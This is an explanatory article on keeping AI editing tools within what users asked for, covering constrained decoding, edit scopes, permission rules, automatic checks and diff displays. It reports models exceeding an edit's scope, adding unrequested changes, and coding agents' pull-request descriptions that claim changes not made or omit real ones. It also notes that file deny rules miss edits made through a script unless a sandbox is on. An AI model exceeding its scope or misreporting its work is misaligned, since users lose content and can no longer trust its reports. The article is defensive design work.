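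In a separate run, a 7-billion-parameter model sometimes generated line numbers beyond the end of the file. The finite-state machine checks that a range consists of digits, but not that the lines exist. Liu's resolver can reject such a range or shorten it to fit. Rejecting it is safer, since a bad line number suggests that the model has lost track of its position in the file. Blocking numbers above the last line during generation would be a small change, similar to what Zhang and colleagues do with column names.

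The speed figures are also upper limits. Processing a copied range in a single step was 7 to 303 times faster than generating it token by token, depending on the model and the length of the range. From those timings, Liu calculates that complete edits could run up to 29 times faster for documents and 3.4 times faster for Python fixes if every line number is correct. Liu hasn't built the copying step into software that serves many users at once.

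### Making the model state every deletion

*Seq2Edits* (Stahlberg and Kumar, 2020) describes an older system with a rule that would have exposed the missing repair clause. The model divides a sentence into spans, from left to right, and keeps, replaces or deletes each one. Every span must start where the previous one ended, and the last must reach the end of the sentence, so the model can't drop a word by skipping it. To remove a word, the model has to replace it or write a special deletion token.

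Liu doesn't propose this rule for Copy-as-Decode, so applying it there is an untested design inference. The model would have to account for every line of the original once, in order. To lose line 4 of the contract, it would have to write something like this:

```
keep 1-2
replace 3: The buyer shall pay within 21 days of delivery.
delete 4
keep 5
```

The finite-state machine would need to track the next unused line. After "replace 3", it would allow only an operation that starts at line 4. The tool could then count deletions or ask the user to confirm them. For a request like this, it could leave "delete" out of the allowed tokens. The model would also no longer have to choose where each range starts, which removes one source of wrong line numbers.

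Under this rule, the model could still remove the repair clause without using "delete" by replacing lines 3–4 with the payment clause alone. Limiting each replacement to one original line would make that harder, but it would also make merging two paragraphs awkward. The rule also makes it harder to move a clause. Copy-as-Decode can move text by copying ranges in a different order, but here the model would have to delete the clause and retype it elsewhere unless the developer added a "move" operation.

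### Choosing from a fixed list of edits

A developer can also avoid free text entirely. *cartokit* is a program for making interactive maps. The user works with buttons, menus and sliders, and the software updates both the map and the JavaScript code that draws it. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) added a box where the user can describe changes for GPT-5 to make.

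Constrained decoding limits GPT-5 to a fixed list of typed edits, the same ones that the buttons and menus produce, so it doesn't write any JavaScript. "Typed" means that each edit accepts only a certain kind of value. For example, a color must be six hexadecimal digits, and a map layer must be one that exists. If the user asks to see the Democratic vote share by precinct, GPT-5 might return four edits that shade the areas by value, select the data column, divide the values into equal intervals and pick a color scheme. If nothing on the list fits the request, GPT-5 can return an edit called "unknown" to tell the user that it couldn't help.

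Ziegler and colleagues tested this with 18 people who work with map data, two-thirds of them data journalists. Each person tried to reproduce three newspaper maps, using a different tool for each and spending up to 30 minutes per map. They then rated their workload from 0 to 20.

| Tool | Finished the map | Median time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| cartokit, controls and prompts | 18 of 18 | 7 min 11 s | 4.9 |
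| cartokit, controls only | 18 of 18 | 5 min 17 s | 4.3 |
| GitHub Copilot with GPT-5, prompts only | 9 of 18 | Over 30 min | 10.0 |

When participants had both controls and prompts, they made 181 of 2,946 edits (6.14%) through prompts. These figures include a second, open-ended mapping task. Most said they already knew how to make the change with the controls, so describing it in words was extra work. Some gave up on prompts after a single failure. Prompts were most useful for repetitive jobs, such as setting six to nine thresholds on a color scale or copying the styling of one layer to another.

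The controls also made GPT-5's edits easier to check. Participants could look at a menu and see that the setting had changed, while Copilot users had to read hundreds of lines of code. One Copilot user asked for a color scheme and got it, but the new code no longer scaled the map's symbols by size. In cartokit, editing the color doesn't change the size. However, GPT-5 still sometimes added an unrequested edit to its list.

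GPT-5 could also choose the wrong value. When one expert asked for a layer styled by the column `pct_dem_lead`, the Democrats' percentage lead, GPT-5 selected `votes_total` instead. That column exists, so the edit was valid, and the map looked plausible enough that the expert didn't notice.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed list, because Copilot users also had no map controls and had to paste its code into another website to run it. All 18 participants had experience with graphical mapping or drawing software, but only 11 had programmed with a language model before. The Copilot result is out of date. In July 2026, the researchers gave the same tasks to Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which finished two of the three maps unaided and needed two prompts with guidance to finish the third. Users may still prefer controls with better models, because describing a change takes more effort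 than making it with one click.

A fixed list of edits works only where the developer can name the useful ones in advance. Even in cartokit, some participants asked for calculations across layers, which weren't on the list. A contract tool could offer predefined edits for changing a date or renaming a party, but a request to "make this clause clearer" needs free text.

### Why speculative decoding doesn't preserve the original

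*Speculative decoding* is another way to generate text faster. It can look like copying because some versions take tokens from the user's document. A fast method, often a smaller model, proposes the next several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one step, which takes much less time than generating them one by one. The software keeps the proposed tokens before the first one that fails the check. In prompt-lookup decoding, the proposals come from matching passages in the prompt, which for an editing tool includes the original text.

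The check is designed to produce the same distribution of outputs as the main model alone, so over-editing is just as likely as without the speedup. Suppose the lookup proposes "shall" because the original contract has "shall" there, and the main model gives "shall" a probability of 0.9 and "will" a probability of 0.1. The software accepts "shall" 90% of the time and writes "will" the other 10%.

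Liu's method uses the same kind of fast parallel step as speculative decoding, but once the model has chosen a range of lines, the software accepts every token in it without checking. A tool can also combine the two methods, copying the unchanged lines exactly and using speculative decoding to write the new text faster.

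## Limiting what an edit may touch and checking it automatically

A model can copy unchanged lines exactly and still leave out the repair clause or choose the wrong map data. Software can catch some of these mistakes by comparing the edited copy with the original before saving anything. To do this, it needs an *edit scope*, the set of places and kinds of content that an edit may change.

A model can exceed the scope that a prompt sets for an edit. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the models still made about two-thirds as much excess change as they did without that instruction. Software can enforce the scope by blocking any edit that breaks it before the edit reaches the document. Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation that a prompt influences what the model tries to do, while the program's permission rules determine what it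 can do.

### Selections, locks and masks

The simplest way to limit an edit is to confine it to a selected passage. The model rewrites the selection, and the tool joins the result to the original text before and after it, so the surrounding text stays the same. Davineni's settings editor narrows the selection to a single value, leaving every byte outside that value unchanged.

The model can still change anything inside the selection. If the user selects the whole supplier clause to fix one spelling, the model can also replace "shall". Errors can also occur at the edges of a selection. If the user leaves out the final period and the model adds one, the clause ends with two. And if the tool stores the selection as character positions, those positions go out of date as easily as line numbers do.

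A lock instead leaves the whole document editable except for certain regions or cells. *Editing as Language (2026)* describes agents that edit their own context, the text a model reads before each step. The block with the system's instructions is locked. Software checks each edit before applying it, and an edit that touches the locked block changes nothing.

A lock protects the characters in a region but not what they depend on. In a spreadsheet, locking the cell with an invoice total preserves its formula, but the total still changes if the tool edits a quantity that the formula uses.

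Image tools can enforce a selection pixel by pixel. The user paints a mask, the model generates a new picture, and software combines the two:

final pixel = m × new pixel + (1 − m) × original pixel

The mask m is 1 where the edit applies and 0 elsewhere, so every pixel outside the mask comes from the original. Many tools use values between 0 and 1 near the edge to hide the seam, and those pixels also change. Saving as a JPEG can alter pixels anywhere in the image because the format discards detail. A mask that fits an object exactly can still be too small for the request. If the user masks only a parked car and removes it, the car's shadow stays on the road.

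### Permitted files

Coding agents work on whole folders, so their most basic scope is a list of files. In Claude Code, a project can protect its signed contracts with this setting:

```
{"permissions": {"deny": ["Edit(/contracts/signed/**)"]}}
```

The program checks the rule each time the model calls an editing tool. Deny rules override rules that allow an action or require the user's approval first, so a narrower "allow" rule can't make an exception to a deny rule.

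Such rules can miss some ways of changing a file. According to Anthropic, a deny rule covers the built-in file tools and the common shell commands that Claude Code recognizes, such as `sed`, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. To block that, the user has to turn on the sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict what commands can access. Some valid rules also have no effect. Claude Code accepts `Write(/contracts/signed/**)` as a deny rule but never matches edits against it.

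The sandbox doesn't replace the rules. According to a University of Vermont guide, it covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not the built-in tool for reading files. An organization can also set a deny rule that its users can't override, whereas users can widen what sandboxed commands may read. For files that must not change, a developer can detect changes, however they were made, by comparing every file in the folder with a saved copy after the agent finishes.

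### Permitted kinds of change

A scope can also limit what kind of change the tool makes, for example by allowing spelling corrections but no changes to numbers. English Wikipedia has a similar rule for people. Its guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite article content, except for translation, which has separate rules, and for suggested refinements to an editor's own writing. The editor has to review the suggestions, and the model must not add content of its own. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes a version of the guideline that has "basic copyedits" in place of "refinements".

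Wikipedia's information page on large language models, which is not policy, defines basic copyediting as correcting spelling, punctuation and capitalization, and occasionally removing a redundant word or splitting an overlong sentence. Anything that needs substantial rephrasing counts as rewriting. Volunteers apply this distinction when they review articles, and they can disagree about borderline sentences. The page also warns that a model may not account for the reason behind an article's unusual capitalization. The same problem arises in contracts, where "Goods" with a capital G often has its own definition.

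Software needs a stricter test. For spelling, it could allow a change only if the old word isn't in the dictionary, the new word is, and the two differ by no more than two letters. This test would wrongly reject a correction from "form" to "from", because both are real words, and wrongly allow a change to a customer's name from "Smyth" to "Smith". No comparable test exists for requests like "Make the tone friendlier", so for those software can only list what must not change.

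### Size limits and limits for each request

A cap on an edit's size is the easiest limit to enforce, because software only has to count the changed words or lines in the diff. But it is crude, because a one-character change can do serious harm, and a simple request, such as renaming a supplier throughout a document, can need a very large edit.

The cap therefore has to depend on the request, and so do most other limits. In *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the limits for each request before the editing starts. The limits specify which version of the document the edit applies to, which files and how many lines it may change, and which pieces of text must stay exactly the same. For a test request to change the title of a paper written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, the hand-written limits allowed two changed lines in one file and protected the author's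 name and two section labels. Software enforces the limits, and the model that makes the edit can't loosen them partway through.

To test this, the researchers planted a fault in each edit after the model had prepared it. Each fault broke a rule about, for example, which files could change or which citations had to stay. Two methods that applied patches without such limits saved the fault in 132 and 120 of 180 attempts. Two versions of the system with limits saved none. They also completed 89% and 84% of the tasks, while the methods without limits completed 26% and 32%.

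The researchers also tried Git's three-way merge, which combines two sets of changes to the same file. It merged cleanly in 176 of 180 attempts and saved 123 faults. Git checks whether changes conflict with each other, not whether the user asked for them.

The faults were of the kinds that the limits cover, so catching all of them is less impressive than it sounds. It is more useful to know how often the limits prevented good edits. In an earlier test with 48 attempts per method, tasks succeeded 46 times with limits that a model had written and 44 times with the tightest limits, which the researchers wrote by hand. That difference could be chance, but Chen and colleagues traced at least one failure to limits so tight that the system abandoned a good edit. During development, the system also sometimes protected the text that the user wanted to replace. In the supplier clause, that would mean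 protecting "30 days" when the user has asked for 45.

### An accept-or-reject procedure

These limits can be combined into one procedure that runs on every edit:

1. Save the original and note its version.
2. Apply the model's edit to a copy.
3. Compute a word-level diff between the original and the copy.
4. Reject every change that is outside the permitted files, passages, kinds or size.
5. Compare the protected items in the remaining changes, and reject or flag any that differ without the user having asked for it.
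6. Rebuild the copy from the changes that are left, and run whatever tests the document has.
7. Show the user those changes and say how many the tool rejected. Save only what the user saw, and only if the original is still the version from step 1.

*Protected items* are the small pieces of text that express most of a document's commitments: numbers, names, dates, negations such as "not" and "unless", and modal verbs such as "shall", "must" and "may".

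Suppose the model returns "The supplier will deliver the goods within 90 days after receiving the order." The diff contains four changes. The table shows what happens to each under two different requests:

| Change | "Correct the spelling" | "Put this in plainer English" |
|---|---|---|
| "recieving" to "receiving" | Kept | Kept |
| "shall" to "will" | Rejected, since "shall" is spelled correctly | Flagged as a modal verb |
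| "30" to "90" | Rejected, since it isn't a spelling correction | Rejected as a number |
| "of" to "after" | Rejected, since "of" is spelled correctly | Kept |

For the spelling request, step 4 alone turns the over-edited clause into the minimal edit. For the looser request, step 4 has almost nothing to test, so the protected items matter much more. The list of protected items doesn't include prepositions, so it misses one change, "after", which might move the deadline. Adding "of" to the list would flag a large share of plain-English edits, and users would soon stop reading the flags.

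The tool should compare protected items change by change, because totals for the whole document can match even when the text is wrong. If a model swaps the 30 days for delivery with the 14 days for payment, the contract still contains the same numbers. The tool should compare values as well as spellings, so that it doesn't flag a new number when "thirty days" replaces "30 days".

Negations are harder to check automatically. Changing "is not permitted" to "is prohibited" removes "not" but keeps the meaning. Changing "is liable" to "is exempt from liability" reverses the meaning without using any word on the list.

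As with voting on edits, discarding one change can break another that depends on it, so step 6 tests the rebuilt copy. For prose, rejecting the whole sentence and having the model try again may be safer.

The version check in step 7 prevents an edit from overwriting other people's work. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that reads a paper to change its title while a co-author revises a section of the same file. The agent then writes back the whole file as it first read it, with the new title, and erases the co-author's revision. The title is right and the paper compiles, so neither checking the edit against the request nor compiling the paper reveals the loss.

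### Permitted changes that break something elsewhere

An edit can stay within its scope and still cause errors outside it. Suppose the tool deletes only clause 3 of a contract, as the user asked, and each later clause moves up one number. A sentence on page 20 that refers to "the repairs in clause 4" now points to the clause on ending the agreement. The diff doesn't show that sentence, because its words haven't changed.

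Code has the same problem when a tool renames a function in a file it is allowed to edit and another file still uses the old name. So the tests have to run on the whole project, even if the tool can edit only one file. For a contract, software can list every cross-reference and check that each one still points to the same text. For a spreadsheet, it can recalculate everything and report each cell whose value changed, including cells the tool didn't edit.

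If fixing a failed check would require changes outside the edit's allowed scope, the tool shouldn't make them without permission. It can tell the user, for example, that page 20 also needs a change and ask whether to make it.

### Checking new numbers against the data

Protecting numbers works when they should stay the same. In a research paper or a financial report, new results bring new numbers, and a comparison with the old text can't tell whether they are right. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, check them against the data. For each number it writes, the agent also writes a *recipe*, which is a few lines of Python that compute the number from the raw results. Software reruns the recipe when the agent edits the paper. If the recipe returns r and the paper prints v with d decimals, the number passes when

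|r − v| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d)

For example, if the number printed in the paper is 84.8 and the recipe returns 81.8421, they differ by about 2.96, far more than the 0.05 allowed. To make cheating harder, the recipe must read original data files that haven't changed since the session began, and it may not contain the printed number or do its own rounding.

The researchers planted 138 errors in 24 drafts, which came from eight research projects. Of these, 96 made the paper's own method look 6–13% better, and the other 42 changed a last digit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then revised each draft in response to a critical review, under seven different arrangements:

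| Check | Planted errors left per paper | Agent's turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| Optional tool, with instructions in the prompt | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| Random refusals | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 after the session | 0.12 | 14.0 |
| Automatic message after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Gate that refuses failing edits | 0 | 19.9 |
| Software fills in the number from the recipe | 0 | 7.8 |

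The checks that helped ran automatically and gave the agent the correct value. The optional tool ran the same check as the automatic message and the gate, but the agent had to decide to use it, and the result was about the same as having no check. The random refusals tested whether the gate works merely by making the agent look again. They blocked edits to numbers about as often as the gate did, but gave only a general reminder to make sure the numbers followed from the data. With these refusals, about 47% of the errors remained, compared with 54% with no check.

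The gate left no more errors than a message did, but it needed more than twice as many turns. When the researchers told the agent not to weaken the paper's headline results, it still corrected all 96 flattering errors with either the gate or the message. A message seems enough when someone will check the result, while a gate suits unattended work, where nothing else would catch a wrong number.

These results are very good, but the conditions were favorable. Every planted error was in a number that already had a correct recipe, and all the agents were Claude models. With the optional tool, Claude Haiku 5.5 left 0.83 errors per paper and Claude Opus 5.5 left none, so a stronger or more thorough agent may not need the automatic check. The researchers didn't run those two models without any check, so nobody knows how much the tool contributed.

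A more realistic test used numbers that agents had added on their own. People recomputed 122 of them from the raw data and found 16 errors, of which the recipe check had caught 14. In the other two, the recipe computed something slightly different from what the sentence described, such as 14 data series when the sentence described 12 distinct ones. The check also wrongly flagged 24 of 193 numbers that two model audits had judged correct. Some of these false alarms came from missing or incomplete recipes, which an agent could fix during the session.

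Nguyen and Bagci also found that a broken check can look like a successful one, because neither produces a warning. In early versions, the check did nothing if it ran out of time, looked in the wrong folder when the agent changed directories, and missed edits that the agent made through the shell. A tool should therefore record that each check ran, and treat a missing record as a failure.

Few contracts come with raw data, but software can still recompute parts of them. It can add up the prices in a schedule and compare the result with the stated total, or count 30 days from a start date and compare the result with the stated deadline.

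### Using a language model as the checker

Fixed rules can't check some things, such as whether a rewritten paragraph has kept its meaning. A developer can have a second language model judge the edit, and the result depends on what that model is given as input.

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Editing Gap in LLMs*, compared two ways of checking edits automatically while preparing training data for FineEdit, an editing model. One model carried out thousands of editing requests, and another scored how well each result matched its request, seeing either the full edited text or a Git diff. The researchers kept the results that scored at least nine. People then checked 100 accepted edits from each method and failed any with an unexpected change. They judged 85% of the edits correct when the scoring model had seen the full text and 94% when it had seen a diff. The samples are small,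 so the real gain could be much smaller or larger than nine points, but giving the model a diff takes almost no extra work.

Even with the diff, about one accepted edit in 17 was wrong. The filter also rejected edits that scored below nine, although people judged 66% to 89% of them correct, depending on the type of document. Discarding correct edits does little harm when choosing training examples, but an editing tool that used the same filter to block changes would often block correct ones. The score is better used to decide which changes a person should look at first.

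Checking is harder for a model that sees only the finished document, particularly when something is missing. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and others by deleting it. Nine configurations of general-purpose models and two commercial review services then reviewed the papers. The best, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning, caught 71 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. One of the deleted passages stated that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions.

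Litvak had a language model match the reviews to the planted errors and checked only some of the matches by hand, so the counts may be slightly off. The study also didn't measure false alarms, and the systems that caught more errors generally made more comments. But the result for omissions makes sense, because a contract without a repair clause reads like an ordinary contract, and nothing on the page shows that the clause was removed.

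Unlike these reviewers, an editing tool still has the original. A diff lists the missing repair clause as a deletion even if nobody thought to look for it, and a simple rule can hold every deletion the user didn't request. A diff program should make the comparison because, as Litvak notes, language models did badly at identifying deleted passages on an earlier benchmark called AbsenceBench, even when they had both versions.

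## Showing changes so that a user can judge them quickly

An edit that passes the automatic checks still needs a person's approval. A user should be able to judge a spelling correction in a second or two, but if the tool highlights the whole supplier clause, the user has to reread 13 words to find two swapped letters. Researchers have tested only a few of the choices in how to display edits, and much of the advice on these choices therefore rests on design reasoning.

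### Comparing the saved versions

The display should use the diff that software computes from the two saved versions, because a model's own account of its changes can be wrong. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests (code changes submitted for review) from five coding agents. A scoring rule flagged 1.7% of them because the description matched the changes poorly. Of 432 descriptions that the researchers judged at least partly wrong, 45% claimed changes that weren't there and 22% left out significant ones.

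The 1.7% figure is rough, because in a hand-checked sample the rule found only 55% of the clearly wrong descriptions, and about a quarter of its flags were mistaken. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally match their diffs well. But even a rare omission is a problem for someone looking for unrequested changes, because they can't tell from the description where to look.

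Having a language model compute the diff would be slow and unreliable. In *BDiff*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested several diff tools on about 3,000 pairs of file versions from real projects. GPT-5-mini reported no difference in 183 pairs that did differ. It took 38 seconds on average, while Git took 0.05 seconds.

### Line, word and character diffs

Here is the over-edited supplier clause compared by line, by word and by character. Brackets mark removals and braces mark additions:

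A line-level diff shows the whole old line and the whole new one, so the user has to compare them to find what changed. Suppose a tool replaces "The supplier shall deliver the goods within 30 days of recieving the order." with "The supplier will deliver the goods within 30 days after receiving the order." The edit corrects a spelling mistake, but it also changes "shall" to "will" and "of" to "after", which could matter in a contract. Highlighting the three changed words would help the user find and judge each change quickly.

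WORD
The supplier [-shall-]{+will+} deliver the goods within 30 days
[-of-]{+after+} [-recieving-]{+receiving+} the order.

CHARACTER
The supplier [-sha-]{+wi+}ll deliver the goods within 30 days
[-o-]{+a+}f{+ter+} rec[-i-]e{+i+}ving the order.
```

Over-editing is obvious in the word diff but hidden in the line diff. The character diff marks the least text but is the hardest to read, because the user has to reassemble "shall" and "will" from fragments.

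Marking individual characters helps in a misspelled word, where it shows which letters changed, but it is risky in numbers. If "30" becomes "90", a character diff marks only the first digit, which is easy to overlook. Marking whole words and whole numbers is the better default for prose, though this advice is based on reasoning about how people read, not on an experiment.

Code review tools often combine units, such as lines and words, to show changes. GitHub's *Better Word Highlighting in Diffs* (2014) announced that the site would highlight individual changed words instead of the entire changed section. GitClear's *30% Less is More* compared the company's own finer diff with GitHub's on 12,683 pull requests and estimated that reviewers would have 22–31% fewer changed lines to read. The reduction comes partly from treating some changed lines as having no real effect, so reviewers could miss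 a change that matters if the tool misclassifies it.

### How software lines up two versions

Before it can mark anything, the software has to decide which old words correspond to which new ones. InkSync does this with edit distance, counted in words. To compare "supplier shall deliver" with "supplier will deliver", the software fills in a table. Each cell holds the fewest word changes that turn the old words down to that row into the new words across to that column:

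| Old ↓ / New → | (nothing) | supplier | will | deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| supplier | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| shall | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| deliver | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The cells in the top row and left column count only insertions or only deletions. For every other cell, if the two words match, the software copies the number from the cell diagonally up and to the left. If they differ, it adds one to the smallest of the numbers above, to the left and on that diagonal.

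The bottom-right cell gives the total, which is one change. The software then works backwards from that cell to find the steps that led to it. A downward step in the table deletes an old word, a step to the right inserts a new one, and a diagonal step keeps or replaces a word. Here all three steps are diagonal, keeping "supplier", replacing "shall" with "will" and keeping "deliver".

Every step goes down, right or both, so the matched words must come in the same order in both versions. A moved passage therefore appears as a deletion and an insertion. Suppose a tool moves the repair clause in the five-line contract from line 4 to line 2. A line diff shows the clause inserted at line 2 and deleted from its old position, with the other four lines unchanged.

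Suppose the tool changes "free of charge" to "at a fair price" while moving the clause. The display already marks the whole clause as deleted in one place and new in another, so nothing draws attention to the altered words, and in a long contract the two copies could be pages apart.

Lu and colleagues designed BDiff to find such moves. It starts from an ordinary line diff, compares all the deleted lines with all the added ones, and chooses the pairings that best explain the change. It can then report a move together with the edits inside the moved block. In files with planted changes, BDiff identified 95% of all changes but only about 83% of moved or copied blocks. By default it ignores single-line moves because they cause false matches, so a developer would have to change that setting for a contract with one paragraph per line.

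### Which kind of diff people prefer

Lu and colleagues also asked five software engineers and five graduate students to rate the tools on 300 real changes to Python, Java and XML files. Two people scored each result from 1 to 6.

| Tool | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| BDiff | Lines, with moved and copied blocks | 5.73 |
| ldiff | Lines, with moved and updated lines | 5.04 |
| Git | Lines | 4.61 |
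| GPT-5-mini | Language model | 4.13 |
| GumTree | Syntax tree | 4.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | Language model | 1.53 |

A syntax-aware tool such as GumTree parses the code into functions, statements and expressions, then compares those. This should suit programmers, and *A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool* (2024) cites experiments in which such diffs helped professional developers understand complex changes. GumTree did worse in a study by Lu and colleagues than in an earlier one. They suggest this was because their changes were more complicated and half their raters worked in industry, where syntax-tree diffs are less familiar.

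The way the researchers collected the scores also affected them. Raters gave a 1 whenever a tool failed to process a change, which lowered the scores of the language models and, on XML, GumTree. The researchers' own tool scored highest, although some raters found its results confusing when it reported many moves at once. More importantly, the raters judged how well each diff explained a change, but the study didn't test whether a better-rated diff helps people catch errors.

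### Inline, side by side, and how much context

An *inline* display puts the old and new wording in the same sentence, as in the word diff of the supplier clause. It works well for small edits to prose because the user can read the new word in place. If the tool has rewritten most of a sentence, the inline version breaks into alternating fragments of old and new text. A side-by-side display keeps both versions readable but needs a wide screen and good alignment. One of Lu and colleagues' raters complained of having to match up the two sides of GumTree's display by hand.

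Laban and colleagues let InkSync users choose between inline display and a hover mode. In hover mode, the draft shows only the original text, and the comparison appears when the user points to an underlined passage. This makes the draft easier to read, but the user has to point to each underline to see the proposed changes. A reasonable default is inline display for small edits and side-by-side display for rewritten sentences, though this recommendation also rests on design reasoning.

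The display also needs some unchanged text around each edit. In InkSync's example, where the draft contains "a trip too Paris", the prompt has the model suggest an edit that displays as "trip too to Paris", because "too to" alone would be hard to judge. For a contract, the full sentence and the clause number are a sensible minimum.

Hiding unchanged text makes a forty-page contract quick to check, but the user should be able to expand any hidden part. The tool should automatically show unchanged text that an edit affects, such as a cross-reference that now points to the wrong clause.

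Showing the user's request beside the edit may help too. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as written by a language model and included the supposed prompt in the label. Participants looked at the labelled passages longer, up to 60% longer in complex code. The distance their eyes jumped between fixations, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, stayed about the same.

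Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. This gives some support for displaying the request, but the files were entirely new code rather than edits. The researchers also didn't measure how many faults people found, so the extra time isn't evidence of better checking.

### Grouping changes and accepting them

A tool that makes 40 changes to a contract could list them in page order or group them by purpose. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018) tested grouping with 28 developers and students, who reviewed changes to a small Java game. Half received a new feature and some restructuring in one pull request, and the others received them as two separate pull requests. Those with separate pull requests reported fewer false positives, but they didn't find more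 real defects or understand the purpose of the changes better.

The study had 14 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Still, its results suggest grouping changes to reduce false alarms, but not relying on this to prevent missed errors. *CG-Diff* (2026) groups code changes by which functions call one another, but its comparison with GitHub was a qualitative study of seven developers, too few to settle the question.

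Grouping changes also makes it safer to accept several at once. Suppose 37 of the 40 changes are spelling corrections, two replace "shall" with "will", and one changes a number. With a single "accept all" button, the user may check a few corrections, find them harmless and approve the rest unseen. A safer design has one button for the 37 spelling corrections and requires the user to decide on each of the other three separately. Software should sort the changes by fixed rules, such as a check against the list of protected items, because a model that treats "shall" as an error could label its replacement a spelling correction.

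The riskiest group of changes should probably come first. *First Come First Served* (2022) cites evidence that developers start reviewing with the first file listed. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which reviewers who started with the test code found more defects in it and the same share in the main code. Order can affect what people find, though this evidence comes from code, not contracts.

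When changes depend on one another, such as the replacements of a supplier's old name, the tool should let the user accept or reject them all in a single decision and still inspect each one.

InkSync lets users decide on each edit in the draft, or use "Accept All" and "Dismiss All" buttons for the edits that come from one chat request. When two suggestions cover overlapping text, it displays only the most recent, so the user can't accept two incompatible edits. The drawback is that the user no longer sees the earlier suggestion. A user who wants alternatives can ask for three to five versions of a passage, which appear in a menu below it.

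InkSync flags new information with a warning beside the "Accept" and "Dismiss" buttons. After running the suggested searches, the user can mark the edit as verified, incorrect or unsure. In a user study, these aids reduced the number of inaccurate edits people accepted. But the warning covers only additions, so it wouldn't appear if an edit deleted a repair clause. A tool for contracts would need separate warnings for deletions and for changes to protected items.

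Usage data from a deployed tool suggest that people look at diffs when they can. *PaperDebugger* (Hou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for Overleaf, a website for writing academic papers. Over about nine months, users viewed 4,593 diffs and inserted 2,697 patches. The difference between those numbers isn't a rejection rate, because users also copied 3,214 suggestions. The counts also don't measure how carefully users read.

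### Summaries of code changes

A word diff works for prose because the user can read the result. Someone who struggles to read code may need an explanation of what the change does. In *NaturalEdit*, Tang, Meininger and colleagues (2026) built an extension for the code editor VS Code that shows a plain-language summary of a piece of code. The developer describes a change, and the model first edits the summary, with additions in green and deletions in red. After the developer corrects or approves the new summary, the model changes the code. The extension then shows a code diff and an updated summary with the changes marked. Pointing to part of the summary highlights the matching code.

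Twenty experienced programmers each used NaturalEdit for one set of tasks and a simpler version for another. The simpler version had a fixed summary with no links to the code, and users had to edit the summary by hand.

| Measure | NaturalEdit | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done correctly | 95.0% | 81.7% |
| Average time | 20.9 min | 19.3 min |
| Median rating for checking modified code, out of 7 | 6 | 4 |

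People got more tasks right with NaturalEdit than with the other version tested, in about the same time. It's unclear whether the summary diffs caused the improvement, because the two versions differed in several features. Both versions also had summaries, so the study doesn't show how either would compare with a good code diff alone.

Summaries can leave out the details that matter most. Tang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on two sets of editing problems and found that it solved slightly fewer when it worked through a summary than when it received the instruction directly. Most of the errors arose when the summary omitted or simplified an important detail, such as a boundary condition. For example, "Returns a list of late orders" accurately describes the `late_orders` function before and after the change from `>` to `>=`, so comparing the two summaries would show no difference.

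Making summaries more detailed doesn't fully solve this. Two computer science researchers rated how clearly each summary diff showed the important changes. The most detailed summaries in paragraph form scored lowest, averaging 3.75 out of 5, partly because harmless rewording hid the changes that mattered. A summary helps the user find the right part of the code and understand its purpose, but the user should decide whether to approve a change by reading the code diff.

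### Changes that a text diff doesn't show

A text diff can be blank even when the file has changed in ways the user would care about, because documents contain more than their visible words.

| Change | Why a text diff can miss it | What the tool could display |
|---|---|---|
| A defined term loses its bold type | The words are identical | Old and new formatting beside the passage |
| A number replaces the formula that produced it | The cell displays the same value | The formula as well as the value |
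| A comment disappears, or a link leads somewhere else | The comment or address isn't part of the visible text | A separate list of changes to comments, links and document properties |
| A line of Python moves right by four spaces | Some diff settings ignore spaces | Visible marks for spaces and tabs |

Syntax-aware diffs can also miss changes. In Lu and colleagues' tests, GumTree reported no differences for 128 pairs of files that did differ, because it doesn't detect changes in formatting. A tool for prose can reasonably hide extra spaces by default, as long as it shows how many such changes it has hidden.

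Comparing the formatting codes in two Word files would raise false alarms, because a heading looks the same whether its style or a direct setting makes it bold. *WordInferBench* (2026), a test of agents that edit Word documents, avoids this by reading the final formatting that Word computes. It also checks separately whether the agent preserved the content it wasn't supposed to change. An editing tool could check both the final formatting and the preserved content before asking the user for approval.

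### Marks that don't depend on color

Users should be able to recognize changes without relying on color, because about 8% of men of northern European descent have some difficulty telling red from green, and a black-and-white printout removes the distinction for everyone. InkSync displays deleted words in red with a line through them and new words in green, so only the deletions are recognizable without color. Underlining the insertions or putting a plus sign before them would make them recognizable too. For someone using a screen reader, the tool should supply words such as "deleted: shall; inserted: will", and every control should work from the keyboard.

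Colors can confuse even people with normal color vision. A Mozilla bug report by a user named botond, *diff highlighting is counterintuitive when there are whole-line changes*, describes a code review tool that used light yellow in two ways. If part of a line had changed, the tool marked that part in dark yellow and the rest in light yellow. If the whole line had changed, it marked all of it in light yellow, so the same color could mean either "unchanged" or "changed". Mozilla fixed the problem. The general rule for designers is to give each mark one meaning and leave unchanged text plain.

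### Tracked changes in word processors

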